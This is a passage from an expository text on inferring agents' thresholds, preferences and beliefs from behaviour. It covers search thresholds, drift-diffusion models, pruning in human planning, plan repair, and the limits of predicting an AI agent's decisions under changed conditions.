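If the offers instead range from 0 to 2, the expected gain from another look when the current offer is $z$ becomes $(2-z)^2/4$. Setting this equal to 0.02 gives a threshold of 1.72, while the fixed standard stays at 0.8. The observer can tell the two searchers apart without seeing the rejected offers, because the optimal searcher now takes 7.1 looks on average and the one with the fixed standard takes 1.7. Both averaged 5 looks before the range changed.

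An initial threshold of 0.8 could also come from a searcher that pays nothing to look but discounts by a factor of 0.976 per look, or from one that accepts any offer in the top fifth of the range.

| Searcher | Threshold, offers 0 to 1 | Threshold, offers 0 to 2 | Average looks, offers 0 to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays 0.02 per look | 0.80 | 1.72 | 7.1 |
| Discounts by 0.976 per look | 0.80 | 1.60 | 5.0 |
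| Accepts the top fifth | 0.80 | 1.60 | 5.0 |
| Fixed standard of 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.7 |

The discounting searcher's threshold doubles because all its prospects double in value. The observer can tell it apart from the top-fifth searcher by making offers arrive half as often. With offers between 0 and 1, the discounting searcher then accepts any offer of at least 0.73, while the top-fifth searcher still requires at least 0.8.

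If the observer had doubled the look cost along with the offers, the result would not have distinguished the optimal rule from the top-fifth rule. Both thresholds would have been 1.6, because doubling everything only changes the units.

An observer who is sure that the threshold is derived from the look cost can use it to work out that cost. If the highest rejected offer is 0.78 and the lowest accepted one is 0.83, the cost lies between 0.014 and 0.024. But the same calculation also produces a look cost for the searcher with the fixed standard, whose threshold isn't derived from one. When offers run from 0 to 2, that searcher's threshold of 0.8 implies a look cost of 0.36, 18 times the figure from the original offers. An observer who saw only one environment could not have discovered that the threshold was fixed. If the implied cost jumps when only the offers have changed, that is good evidence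 that the threshold isn't derived from the cost.

The test isn't conclusive, because a derived threshold depends on what the searcher believes about the offers. A searcher that derives its threshold but hasn't noticed that the offers have improved will also go on accepting 0.8, at least for a while. The observer can let the searcher see many of the new offers first, or use bets to find out what it believes.

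### How much evidence an agent wants

Some thresholds apply to evidence. In the drift-diffusion model, which Roger Ratcliff introduced in 1978, an agent choosing between two options gathers noisy evidence over time. The evidence $x$ starts at zero and changes by

$$dx = \mu\,dt + \sigma\,dW,$$

where the drift $\mu$ is the average rate at which evidence favours the better option, $dW$ is a random increment, and $\sigma$ sets the size of the noise. The agent picks the better option if $x$ reaches a bound $h$, and the worse one if it reaches $-h$ first. A high bound makes the agent slow and accurate.

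Srivastava, Holmes and Simen (2016), in *Explicit moments of decision times for single- and double-threshold drift-diffusion processes*, give formulas for the error rate and the mean decision time. With no initial bias, they amount to

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2\mu h/\sigma^2}}, \qquad \text{mean time} = \frac{h}{\mu}\tanh\!\Big(\frac{\mu h}{\sigma^2}\Big).$$

The choice probability depends only on the product of drift and bound, relative to the noise. With $\sigma = 1$, an agent with drift 1 and bound 1 is correct 88% of the time, and so is an agent with drift 0.5 and bound 2. Their mean decision times are 0.76 and 3.05, so measuring decision times distinguishes the two agents.

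If the drift equals the difference in value between the options, choice probabilities follow a softmax with $\beta = 2h/\sigma^2$. A cautious agent and an agent with strong preferences therefore look alike to an observer who sees only choices. *Algorithmic Decision Processes* (2023) likewise decomposes the utility that an observer infers from choice frequencies into the product of a "neural" utility and an acceptance threshold.

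To recover both parameters, let $p$ be the frequency of correct choices, $T$ the mean time and $k$ half the log-odds of a correct choice. Then

$$\mu = \sigma\sqrt{\frac{k(2p-1)}{T}}, \qquad h = \frac{k\sigma^2}{\mu}.$$

Both agents have $k = 1$ and $2p - 1 = 0.76$. A mean time of 0.76 gives a drift of 1, and a mean time of 3.05 gives a drift of 0.5.

Multiplying the drift, bound and noise $\sigma$ by the same number doesn't change the agent's choices or decision times, so researchers fix the noise by convention. Srivastava and colleagues report that the usual value is 0.1, which *Neural evidence accumulation persists after choice to inform metacognitive judgments* uses. *Semantic influences on object detection* instead sets it to 1 and interprets the drift as a signal-to-noise ratio. An agent with drift 1 and bound 1 when $\sigma = 1$ has drift 0.1 and bound 0.1 when $\sigma = 0.1$.

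The two walkers in Section 2 chose A 82% and 95% of the time at a detour of 2 steps. If the second walker has the same drift as the first but twice the bound, it takes 2.9 times as long to decide. If it has the same bound but twice the drift, it takes 0.7 times as long. Response times can therefore show whether the second walker is more careful, but they can't show that it cares more about the goals, because keeping the first walker's drift and halving both the noise and the bound would produce the same choices and times as doubling the drift.

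### What response times can and can't establish

Measured response times also include the time it takes to see the options and press a button. Suppose this adds 0.3 to the mean decision time of 0.76, and the observer ignores it. The observer then estimates a drift of 0.85 and a bound of 1.18, when both are really 1. The standard deviation of the response times helps avoid this error, because a constant delay doesn't change it. It is 0.58 for the agent with drift 1 and 2.34 for the agent with drift 0.5.

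The bound may also change during a decision. *Testing the Drift-Diffusion Model* (Fudenberg, Newey and colleagues, 2019) proves that if the drift is not zero, choices and response times together determine the drift and the whole path of the bound once the noise scale is fixed. The bound at time $t$ is the log-odds of a correct choice among decisions made at that moment, divided by twice the drift. If an agent with drift 1 is right 88% of the time when it decides at time 0.5 but 73% of the time when it decides at time 2, its bound has fallen from 1 to 0.5.

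Their theorem also makes the model testable, because the estimated drift and bound imply exactly one distribution of decision times. The test needs the full distribution, since some constant bound will fit any mean accuracy above one half and any mean time. With three options, the drifts must also add up. If the drift is 1 for A against B and 0.5 for B against C, it must be 1.5 for A against C. All three pairs must also have the same bound.

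*Time will tell* (2018) assumes only that the drift favours the option with the higher utility. This suits an observer who wants to know the direction of a preference but not its strength.

To tell whether the bound is derived or independent, the observer has to change what accuracy is worth. For example, an agent might judge whether dots on a screen move left or right, a task in which a larger prize doesn't make the dots any clearer. The agent knows that the drift is 1 in one direction or the other, and each unit of time reduces its reward by 1. If a correct answer earns 5.6, the best bound is 1. Doubling the prize raises the best bound to 1.41, which increases accuracy from 88% to 94% and the mean time from 0.76 to 1.26. An agent with an independent bound behaves as before. The test works less well when the agent chooses between goods, because larger stakes then change the drift too.

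A derived bound isn't always constant. In *Stochastic Choice and Optimal Sequential Sampling* (2015), the agent doesn't know how different the options are. If the evidence is still close to zero after a long time, the agent concludes that the options are probably about equally good and becomes more willing to stop. A falling bound fits this account, but an agent that loses patience would also show one.

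### Pruning after large losses

Planners need thresholds too, because they can't follow every possible sequence of actions to its end. In *Bonsai Trees in Your Head*, Huys, Eshel and colleagues (2012) tested whether people stop thinking a plan through once it leads to a large loss. They call this pruning, because the possible futures form a tree.

Forty-six volunteers learned a map of six states with two exits each. From a random start they made between 2 and 8 moves, trying to earn as much as possible. Most moves gained 140 or 20 pence or lost 20, but a few brought a large loss, which was 70 pence for 15 people, 100 for 16 and 140 for the other 15. Pruning cost the 140-pence group nothing, because one of the best routes always avoided the large loss. In the other groups the best route sometimes led through the large loss to a big gain, and pruning cost the 70-pence group the most.

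Huys and colleagues compared models of how people valued each move. A model that looked ahead to the end of every sequence gave the higher value to the person's actual choice 77% of the time. The next model let people stop thinking with some probability $g$ at each depth and count everything beyond as zero. Like the risk that a task ends early, this has the effect of a discount factor, here $1-g$. The pruning model added a separate probability $s$ of stopping after a large loss:

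$$Q = r + (1-s)\,V_{\text{next}} \ \text{ after a large loss}, \qquad Q = r + (1-g)\,V_{\text{next}} \ \text{ otherwise}.$$

This model fitted better, even after a penalty for the extra parameter. The estimate of $s$ exceeded that of $g$ in 40 of the 46 people. In the best model, people were also attracted to states that had usually led to good things. With one move left, for example, they took a loss of 20 instead of a gain of 20 about 40% of the time, because the losing move led to a state from which they had often gone on to a big gain. The best model accounted for 91% of choices.

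Loss aversion, which means giving losses more weight than equal gains, is the obvious alternative explanation to pruning. Suppose a loss of 100 is followed by a gain of 140. Someone who prunes at the loss values the sequence at −100. Someone who considers the whole sequence but weights the loss as 240 reaches the same value, since −240 + 140 = −100. Changing the gain that follows the loss distinguishes the two explanations. If the gain is 20, the pruner's value is still −100, but the loss-averse person's falls to −220. Huys and colleagues fitted models with both features and found that people weighted the largest loss about 1.4 times as heavily as the largest gain. Pruning still improved the fit, but adding loss aversion to the best model did not.

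Huys and colleagues argue that pruning is an independent threshold by comparing the groups. If people pruned only when it helped, the 70-pence group should have pruned least. But they found no difference in $s$ between the groups, and models with separate parameters for each group did worse after the penalty for complexity. They conclude that large losses trigger pruning as a reflex, whether or not it helps.

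The model can reproduce the one pattern that seems to count against this, even with constant stopping probabilities. People in the 70-pence group accepted a large loss at the start of a short plan but avoided the same loss deep inside a longer one, as if they pruned only when the planning got hard. Constant probabilities produce the same pattern because their effects build up with depth in these particular sequences. A bigger worry is that the study, with 15 or 16 people in each group, could have missed a modest difference.

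The experiment also doesn't locate the cutoff. The model treats losses of 20 as ordinary and losses of 70 or more as large, so if everyone shares one cutoff, it could lie anywhere in between.

### Pruning improbable branches

When actions have uncertain results, a planner can also ignore the unlikely results. *Heuristic pruning of decision trees at low probabilities and probability discounting* (Sass, Gönner and colleagues, 2025) studied this in 57 adults aged 18 to 35 and 50 aged 65 to 75. Participants steered a spaceship between six planets, which added or removed fuel, for three steps at a time. At each step they could move to the next planet with certainty or jump to a more distant one. A jump reached its target with probability 90% in some rounds and 50% in others, and otherwise landed on one of the two planets beside the target.

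A planner that follows every branch for three steps considers $4^3 = 64$ branches. If it treats each jump as certain to succeed, it considers $2^3 = 8$. In simulations, planners using this shortcut earned as much as full planners when jumps were reliable and 89% as much when they weren't.

Sass and colleagues compared four models, which either kept or pruned the unlikely branches and either did or didn't discount uncertain rewards. Suppose the target is worth 20 points and the planets beside it are worth −20 each. A full planner values an unreliable jump at 0, and a pruner values it at 20. A pruner who also discounts uncertain rewards, at the average rate for the younger adults, values it at 5.2. If the planets beside the target were also worth 20, the full planner would value the jump at 20, and the two pruners' values would stay the same.

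Both pruning models clearly beat both full-planning models in each age group and at each level of reliability. The version with discounting did slightly better, and older adults discounted uncertain rewards far more steeply. Sass and colleagues assumed that people didn't discount later rewards, because their data couldn't separate such discounting from planning fewer steps ahead.

People pruned branches with probabilities of 5% and 25%, and kept those with 50% or more. A fixed cutoff between 25% and 50% would explain this, but so would following only the most likely outcome. A threshold that weighs lost earnings against saved work would fit too, since it may be worth giving up 11% of the earnings to skip seven-eighths of the work. Sass and colleagues leave the question open. They suggest making pruning more expensive to see whether people stop, and varying the probabilities to see whether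 pruning depends on their absolute size or their ratio.

### Depth, value and rank filters

A planner could also ignore outcomes because they are far away or because they are small. *Environmental stochasticity reduces human planning effort* (Lei, Olieslagers and colleagues, 2026) compared three such filters. Participants moved down a branching tree of treasure chests, going left or right at each row. Each chest had a label from 1 to 9, which was normally its value in points.

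A depth filter keeps only chests in the next few rows, a value filter keeps chests with labels above some cutoff, and a rank filter keeps a set number of chests with the highest labels. A chest labelled 9 in a distant row passes the value filter but not the depth filter. Adding 2 to every label would let more chests pass a value filter with a fixed cutoff, but wouldn't change which chests the other two filters keep.

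Three experiments, with 100 people each, introduced different kinds of uncertainty at five levels. In one, some chests paid a random amount regardless of their labels; in another, labels changed during the walk; and in the third, the walker sometimes went the opposite way. Lei and colleagues then asked what people adjusted as uncertainty rose. In one family of models the filter's cutoff could change with the inverse temperature $\beta$ fixed, and in another $\beta$ could change with the cutoff fixed.

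The best models in all three experiments had a depth filter with a constant cutoff and a $\beta$ that fell as uncertainty rose. They also treated the tree as if its labels and moves were certain. So the depth limit behaved like a constant as uncertainty varied, and people adapted by responding less sharply to differences in value.

The fall in $\beta$ is harder to interpret. If a fraction $q$ of chests pay a random amount averaging 5, a chest with label $l$ is worth $(1-q)l + 5q$ on average, so unreliability multiplies every difference in value between routes by $1-q$. A person who calculated these averages and kept $\beta$ constant would choose exactly like one who took the labels at face value and multiplied $\beta$ by $1-q$. A fall in $\beta$ of up to that size could therefore be a correct allowance for bad labels.

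Two findings support the interpretation that people put in less effort. When every label was meaningless, people still leaned towards higher ones, which someone calculating averages would not do. They also made their first choice faster as uncertainty rose. In the drift-diffusion model, smaller differences in value slow decisions if the bound stays the same, so faster choices suggest that people settled for less evidence or planned less.

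Lei and colleagues show in simulations that weighing reward against effort would make $\beta$ fall in this way. They also mention work that treats pruning after large losses as a strategic adjustment of effort, which conflicts with the view that it is a reflex.

### When to repair or abandon a plan

Plans can also fail while an agent is carrying them out, for instance when an airline cancels a flight halfway through a trip. *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon* (Tewari, 2026) derives thresholds for deciding what to do next. The paper is purely theoretical and does not fit parameters to any agent's behaviour.

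Suppose the damage affects a share $x$ of the remaining $n$ actions. The payoffs are

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{repair:}\quad & V - \Delta(x) - c_{\text{fix}}(x) - \lambda n D_{\text{fix}}(x),\\
\text{replan:}\quad & V - c_{\text{new}} - \lambda n D_{\text{new}},\\
\text{abandon:}\quad & W.
\end{aligned}$$

Here $V$ is the value of the best new plan, and $\Delta$ is how far a repaired plan falls short of it. $c_{\text{fix}}$ and $c_{\text{new}}$ are the losses from working out each revision. $D_{\text{fix}}$ and $D_{\text{new}}$ measure how much of the old plan each revision changes, and $\lambda$ is the loss per unit of change, for example to people who relied on the old plan. The agent should repair below some level of damage and replan or abandon above it, because repair gets worse as the damage grows and replanning does not.

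In Tewari's main example, a plan of 30 actions is worth 40, and making a new plan subtracts 3 from the payoff. If changes carry no penalty, the agent should replan once the damage exceeds 32% of the plan. The threshold rises to 65% at $\lambda = 0.25$, and the agent should never replan if $\lambda$ is 0.67 or higher. If abandoning the goal is worth 30 and $\lambda = 0.4$, a new plan is worth only 27.4, so the agent should repair the plan until the damage exceeds 66%, then abandon the goal.

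An observer can't tell from a 65% threshold alone whether an agent dislikes changing its actions or has a fixed penalty of 7.8 for adopting any new plan. The observer can distinguish the two by offering a new plan that is closer to the old one. If it changes 40% of the actions instead of 80%, the agent that dislikes changes switches at 48%, while the other still switches at 65%. Even an observer who knew every other term could learn only the product $\lambda n$ from the payoffs, and would have to count the actions to find $\lambda$, the penalty for each change.

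The observer also has to measure damage as the agent does. In a plan of 30 steps where each depends on the one before, losing step 5 affects 26 steps, or 87% of the plan, while losing step 20 affects 37%. An agent with a threshold of 65% would replan in the first case and repair in the second. An observer who counted only the broken step, as if the steps were independent, would measure 3% damage both times and might conclude that the agent had no consistent threshold.

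Persistence can also mislead. Tewari shows that when every revision carries a fixed penalty, the best policy is to tolerate small problems. The agent then keeps a plan it would never choose if switching carried no penalty, so an observer shouldn't infer that it prefers the old plan. If each repair makes the plan more awkward to run, an agent that has made many repairs may replan after damage it would earlier have patched.

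A rule that looks rigid may come from a calculation. An agent that replans after every failure, without checking the damage, seems to follow a fixed convention. But if failures in its environment are always severe and replanning is better than giving up, checking would never change its decision, so skipping the check is optimal. To distinguish the two, an observer would have to see whether the agent starts checking once it has learned that failures are sometimes minor.

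## Beliefs and preferences

An agent's choice depends on both what it wants and what it expects to happen. Suppose the walker can reach goal A by a short path of 3 steps or a long one of 5, and takes the long one. It may dislike the short path, perhaps because of mud, or it may think something blocks that path. An observer with the map knows the short path is clear, but the walker may not.

### When a belief looks like a dislike

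Suppose each step costs 2, and a blockage would force the walker to turn back after 2 steps, so that it walked 2 + 2 + 5 = 9 steps in all. Let $q$ be the probability that the walker assigns to a blockage, and $x$ the penalty it assigns to using the short path at all. The short path then has an expected cost of $6 + 12q + x$, against 10 for the long one, so the walker takes the long path when

$$12q + x > 4.$$

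A walker will take the long way round if it doesn't mind the path but thinks the chance of a blockage is more than one-third. It will also do so if it is sure the path is clear but dislikes it by more than 4, or if $q = 0.2$ and $x = 2$. If the walker chooses by softmax and the observer knows $\beta$, the observer can work out the sum $12q + x$ from the walker's error rate, but not how much of that sum comes from belief.

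To separate the two parts of the sum, the observer has to change one without changing the other. Showing the walker that the path is clear removes the $12q$. The observer could also tell the walker that any blockage would be one step nearer the entrance. The walker would then waste two fewer steps if the path were blocked, so the sum would fall to $8q + x$, and the observer could calculate $q$ from the drop of $4q$.

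The same problem arises with any uncertain reward. An agent that values a prize at 10 and gives itself a 0.5 chance of winning expects to gain 5. So does an agent that values the prize at 20 and gives itself a 0.25 chance. Both will try for the prize whenever the attempt costs less than 5. In general, if $p(s)$ is the agent's belief that the world is in state $s$, and $u(a,s)$ is the worth of action $a$ in that state, then

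$$\sum_s p(s)\,u(a,s) = \sum_s \hat p(s)\left[\frac{p(s)}{\hat p(s)}\,u(a,s)\right]$$

for any other belief $\hat p$ that gives every state some probability. An agent with the belief $\hat p$ and the values in brackets therefore expects the same from every action and makes the same choices. An observer can exclude it only by assuming something about the values, for instance that a prize is worth the same to the agent in every state. Section 4 gave a special case, in which an agent that expects the task to end early looks impatient.

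*Free Energy, Value, and Attractors* cites a related result from statistics, the complete class theorem. A decision rule is admissible if no other rule does at least as well in every state of the world and better in some. According to the theorem, every admissible rule is the best one for at least one combination of prior belief and cost function. Almost any sensible behaviour can therefore be explained by some such combination, so a good fit is only weak evidence that the agent holds the inferred belief.

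### Assuming that the agent is right

Researchers usually avoid the problem by assuming that the agent's beliefs match the true transition probabilities. Rawat and Rust describe the full task as inferring rewards, discounting and beliefs together. Under this assumption, an observer can estimate the beliefs by counting where each action led, and only has to infer the rewards and discounting. Earlier sections made this assumption whenever they used a single $P$ for both the world and the agent's beliefs about it.

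The assumption is reasonable for a commuter who has driven the same roads for years. It is less so for rare events, or for someone new to a city. When it is false, the error ends up in the inferred rewards. Take an entropy-regularised agent with reward function $r$ that believes the transition probabilities are $\hat P$, and let $V$ be the values it assigns to states. If an observer puts the true probabilities $P$ into Cao and colleagues' formula from Section 3, together with the same $V$, the inferred reward is

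$$r(s,a) + \gamma\sum_{s'}\big(\hat P(s'|s,a) - P(s'|s,a)\big)V(s').$$

Suppose an action leads to a state worth 4 with probability 0.75 and otherwise to a state worth 0, but the agent thinks the probability of the better outcome is only 0.25. With $\gamma = 0.5$, the extra term is $0.5 \times (0.25 - 0.75) \times 4 = -1$, so the observer concludes that the agent dislikes the action. The observer can't detect this mistake from the fit, because the inferred rewards reproduce the behaviour exactly.

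Wrongly assuming that an agent's beliefs are correct can lead to bad predictions once those beliefs change. For example, the walker with goals worth 10 and 3 and a step cost of 2 might wrongly believe that goal A, the one worth 10, has a 40% chance of being empty. A then has an expected value of 6, so the critical detour is 1.5 steps instead of 3.5. An observer who knew the step cost and the other goal's value, and assumed the walker's beliefs were correct, would infer that A was worth 6. If the walker then learned that A was certainly there, it would accept a detour of 3 steps, but the observer would expect it to refuse anything over 1.5.

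Tran and colleagues also warn that, in studies of route choice, a learned reward can absorb beliefs and constraints that the model leaves out. Drivers who avoid a road because they think it is closed, or because they can't afford the toll, will seem to dislike the road.

One can also assume less about the agent's beliefs. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) treats a person's odd-looking actions as sensible given a mistaken idea of how the controls work. Someone who thinks a vehicle turns faster than it does will start turning too late, but the late turn isn't evidence of where they want to go. Reddy and colleagues estimate the mistaken idea from behaviour and use it to infer the person's intention. In simulations and a study with 12 participants, this made the inferred intentions more accurate.

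Observers can also infer an agent's beliefs from its behaviour when they know its reward. Rawat and Rust give tennis serves as a case in which the beliefs are identifiable. An observer can safely assume that a server wants to win, so the choice of where to serve shows which serve the player thinks is most likely to work.

### An agent that is right about one environment

Even if an agent's beliefs about its present environment are all correct, an observer may not know what it expects in a changed one. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) work out how far an observer can predict such an agent. They assume the agent picks the decision with the highest expected utility according to an internal causal model, which describes how each variable depends on others and on hidden factors. They call the agent grounded in an environment if its model gives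 the right probabilities for the observable outcomes of every decision there.

Their observer has more information than the observers in earlier sections. The data include examples of every decision and the utility each decision produced, so at first only the agent's beliefs are unknown.

Their main example is a medical AI that chooses between treatments 0 and 1. The patients are of five equally common types, and their blood pressure is at level 0 or 1. The types are hidden, so the observer sees only how often each combination of blood pressure and recovery follows each treatment. A second drug then becomes available that puts every patient's blood pressure at level 1. The table shows two internal models the AI might have.

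| Patient type | Blood pressure before the drug | Treatment that works before the drug | With the drug, first model | With the drug, second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Level 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | Level 0 | 1 | Neither | 0 |
| 3 | Level 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | Level 1 | Both | Both | Both |
| 5 | Level 0 | Neither | 1 | 0 |

Before the drug, both models predict that treatment 1 works for 60% of patients and treatment 0 for 40%, so the AI prefers treatment 1. With the drug, the first model predicts 80% for treatment 1 and 20% for treatment 0. The second predicts 40% for treatment 1 and 80% for treatment 0, so an AI with that model would switch to treatment 0. The AI's behaviour before the drug doesn't show which model it has.

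The observer knows the outcomes for types 1 and 4, because they were already at level 1 and the drug changes nothing for them. Treatment 1 works for both types and treatment 0 for only one, which gives treatment 1 a lead of 0.2. Nobody has seen the other 60% of patients at level 1, and they could shift the lead by 0.6 either way. The advantage the AI assigns to treatment 1 therefore lies between −0.4 and 0.8. Bellot and colleagues express this as two minimum values, −0.4 for the advantage of treatment 1 over treatment 0 and −0.8 for the reverse. Since both are negative, the observer can't rule out either treatment.

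Their first theorem gives the general condition. If the agent has no information about the individual case when it decides, an observer can rule out decision $d^*$ after a change that fixes a variable at $z$ exactly when some other decision $d$ satisfies

$$E_d[Y|z]\,P_d(z) - E_{d^*}[Y|z]\,P_{d^*}(z) \;>\; 1 - P_{d^*}(z),$$

where $Y$ is a utility between 0 and 1. The left-hand side is the lead of $d$ among cases already at $z$, and the right-hand side is the share of cases that were not. If 80% of patients had been at level 1, with treatment 1 curing all of them and treatment 0 a quarter, the lead would have been 0.6 against an unseen share of 0.2. The observer could then have excluded treatment 0. (When the agent does have information about the case, the theorem compares the known cases with all the unseen ones that might show it the same information.)

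An agent is weakly predictable if the observer can exclude at least one decision, and strongly predictable if the observer can exclude all but one. With two treatments, these are equivalent. With ten, weak predictability might be enough for safety if the excluded decision is the dangerous one.

Looser assumptions widen the bounds, as Bellot and colleagues show with the same example:

| What the observer knows | Minimum advantage of treatment 1 | Minimum advantage of treatment 0 |
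|---|---|---|
| The AI's beliefs about present patients are exactly right | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| Those beliefs are off by at most 0.1 | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| The AI pursues its own measure of health, which is good in at least 90% of recoveries | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| Blood pressure will change in some unknown way | −1 | −1 |

The values in the second row are estimates from random sampling, and the exact minimums are slightly lower, at −0.6 and −0.9. The last row is a theorem. If the agent learns that a variable will behave differently but not how, its past behaviour rules out no decision. In the third row, preferences are uncertain again. If the observer knew nothing about how the AI's own measure related to recovery, both values in that row would also be −1.

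An agent's behaviour in new conditions is sometimes predictable. The theorem gives an exact test for this, which an agent passes when the change leads mostly to situations that the observer has already seen. Training in several environments also tightens the bounds. The theorem is a worst-case result, because it counts every internal model that fits the data, however contrived. In the second model, for example, the drug makes treatment 1 stop curing type 2 patients. A doctor who knew why that could not happen would be able to narrow the range. But a good record alone does not justify a confident prediction, even if the agent understands its training environment perfectly and wants exactly what the observer thinks it wants.

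### Inferring beliefs from bets

An observer can measure an agent's belief by offering it bets while keeping the reward fixed. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) proves how much such bets reveal. Its "selection theorems" show that an agent can do well on a family of tasks only if its internal states carry certain information.

In an even-odds bet, the agent predicts whether an event will follow a given sequence of actions, and succeeds if it is right. It should bet on the event if the probability is above one half and against it otherwise. An agent that gives the event a 60% probability therefore makes the same bet as one that gives it 90%. Nayebi constructs two environments in which some events have different probabilities, but the best even-odds bet on each possible event is the same in both. Even perfect betting on all such events reveals only which side of one half each of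 the agent's probabilities is on.

Varying the odds of a lottery reveals how likely the agent thinks an event is. The agent chooses between betting on the event and entering a lottery with a known chance $\lambda$ of success. If success is worth $R$ in either case and the agent believes the event has probability $p$, it bets on the event when $pR > \lambda R$. The $R$ cancels, so the point at which the agent switches depends only on its belief. The two agents that expected to gain 5 from a prize would switch at $\lambda = 0.5$ and $\lambda = 0.25$. Dividing 5 by these beliefs gives prize values of 10 and 20, which distinguish the two agents.

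With $K$ evenly spaced values of $\lambda$, the estimate of the belief is simply the fraction of bets in which the agent picks the event. For example, with lotteries at 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95, an agent that believes the event is 62% likely picks it six times out of ten, so the estimate is 0.6. Nayebi proves that the mean squared error of such estimates is at most

$$2\bar\delta + \frac{1}{4K^2},$$

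where $\bar\delta$ is the agent's average regret, the fraction of its best possible chance of success that it loses by betting badly. For a faultless agent and ten lotteries, the typical error is at most 0.05. A regret of just 1% raises this limit to 0.15, because betting wrongly when $\lambda$ is close to $p$ loses very little. With one lottery, at one half, the limit is 0.5, which is no better than guessing 0.5 every time.

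Nayebi's theorem is about recovering the true probability, which is possible because the theorem assumes the agent does well. A misinformed agent that tries to succeed will also switch at the probability it believes in, but that probability will be wrong and its regret may be high. Comparing an agent's switching points with what actually happens therefore directly tests the assumption that its beliefs are correct.

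If the agent can see the full state of its environment, an observer can also vary the odds by asking about repeated attempts. Suppose a move on ice takes the walker to the intended square 30% of the time, and the walker must predict whether 100 attempts will produce more than $k$ successes or at most $k$. A well-informed walker predicts "more than $k$" for every $k$ up to 29 and "at most $k$" from 30 on. Nayebi's formula converts this switch into an estimate of 0.295. Except for a component that depends on the agent's regret, the error is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of attempts.

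Some beliefs remain hidden even then. In the medical example, type 3 patients recover with treatment 0 but not with treatment 1, so an AI that believed the table would think that choosing treatment 1 harms a fifth of patients. Another AI might believe that type 2 patients recover with either treatment and type 3 patients with neither. It would expect the same recovery rate for each treatment as the first AI does, but think that choosing treatment 1 harms nobody. No bet can reveal which of these an AI believes, because each patient gets only one treatment and nobody sees what the other treatment would have done. Nayebi proves that, in general, knowing every transition probability doesn't settle what would have happened if the agent had acted differently on the same occasion.

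### Estimating costs and beliefs together

Most observers can't offer an agent hundreds of bets, so they have to infer its beliefs and preferences from ordinary behaviour. This can work if the two affect behaviour in different ways and the observer sees enough variation.

Hahn, Wang and Wei (2026), in *Identifiability of Bayesian models of perception*, study simple judgements, such as reporting the angle of a bar seen briefly. A person's answer depends on how common they think each angle is, and on how much worse they consider a large error than a small one. Suppose the penalty for an error is its size raised to the power $m$. Hahn and colleagues prove that, if all trials have the same small amount of sensory noise, a model with power $m_1$ and prior belief $p_1$ predicts the same answers as one with power $m_2$ and prior belief

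$$p_2(\theta) \propto p_1(\theta)\,J(\theta)^{(m_2-m_1)/4},$$

where the Fisher information $J(\theta)$ measures how precisely the person senses the angle $\theta$. If $J$ is four times higher for vertical bars than for diagonal ones, changing the power from 2 to 4 doubles the inferred prior for vertical bars relative to diagonal ones. In simulations with 10,000 trials, models with different powers fitted equally well.

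Varying the sensory noise usually solves the problem, because the competing explanations predict different changes in people's errors as the noise grows. An experimenter can add noise by showing the bar for a shorter time or at lower contrast, without knowing how much noise each condition adds. The proofs assume that the noise is small and that the penalty is a power of the error.

Continuous movement gives an observer more to work with. Straub and Rothkopf (2022), in *Putting perception into action with inverse optimal control for continuous psychophysics*, reanalysed an experiment in which three people followed a blurred, randomly moving blob with a mouse cursor. They assumed that each person minimises

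$$\sum_t \big[(\text{target}_t - \text{cursor}_t)^2 + c\,u_t^2\big],$$

where $u_t$ is the movement at time $t$ and $c$ is a personal cost of effort. The person never sees the target's exact position, so they combine each noisy glimpse with a prediction based on how they think the target moves. That idea may be wrong. The real target had no velocity that carried over from one moment to the next, but a person might believe it did.

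From the paths of the target and cursor, Straub and Rothkopf estimated six quantities:

- how uncertainly the person sees the target
- how uncertainly they see the cursor
- how variable their movements are
- the effort cost $c$
- how much they think the target's position jumps about
- how much they think its velocity changes

Effort costs and false beliefs affect the cursor differently, so they can be separated here. A high effort cost makes the cursor lag behind the target, while a belief in velocity can make it overshoot and then turn back. The scale problem from Section 2 remains, so the model sets the weight on squared distance to 1, and $c$ measures effort only relative to tracking errors.

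Straub and Rothkopf first tested the method on simulated people with known parameters. Two minutes of tracking were enough to estimate a simulated person's uncertainty about the target at between about 0.8 and 1.3 times its true value. Models that left out effort overestimated this uncertainty because they attributed the lag in tracking to poor eyesight. With the real data, the method inferred that two of the three people believed the target had a velocity that it didn't have. The model that allowed for false beliefs also predicted each person's tracking far better than one that included only perception.

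The three people had also taken a standard vision test with the same blobs, which provides an outside check. At all but the lowest contrast, the full model's estimates of visual uncertainty averaged 2.4 times those from the test, compared with 3.5 times for the perception-only model. Allowing for effort and beliefs therefore reduced the discrepancy, but much of it remained. At the lowest contrast, the full model's estimates were 4.4 times those from the test. This may be because people sometimes gave up tracking a blob they could barely see, while the model assumed they were equally averse to effort at every contrast.

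These estimates depend on strong assumptions. The target and cursor have to follow linear equations, and all noise has to be Gaussian, equally large everywhere on the screen, and independent from one sixtieth of a second to the next. The estimates also depend on the form of the cost function. Kreindler and Jameson's result in Section 1 shows that a flexible enough quadratic cost function can make any simple linear controller optimal, so an observer who allowed such a function would have much less basis for attributing a movement to a false belief.

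A method called inverse rational control applies the same idea to other tasks. *Inverse Rational Control* (2018) considers an animal-like agent that forages for food it can't always see and may misunderstand the task. *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (2020) drops the requirement of linear equations. It trains a family of controllers that are optimal for different rewards and different beliefs about the task, then looks for the one that best explains the behaviour. Both papers recovered the right rewards and beliefs, but only for simulated agents that reasoned as the method assumed.

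### False beliefs or cheap reasoning

An agent may also act as if it held a false belief when it doesn't. *Frugal inference for control* (Olivos-Castillo, Schrater and Pitkow, 2025) studies agents that are penalised for extracting information from what they see, for moving, and for missing their target. When the penalty for information is small or the penalty for errors is large, the best strategy is to use all the evidence. Otherwise it is better to leave some uncertainty unresolved and correct the resulting errors by moving more.

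An agent can handle new observations in several equally good ways. One agent may trust each observation too much and keep reversing direction, while another mostly ignores new observations and corrects itself gradually. Olivos-Castillo and colleagues show that each looks like a perfect reasoner with a mistaken model of the world, even though both know exactly how the world works. The first seems to believe that the world oscillates and is very noisy, and the second seems to believe that it is unstable but has little noise.

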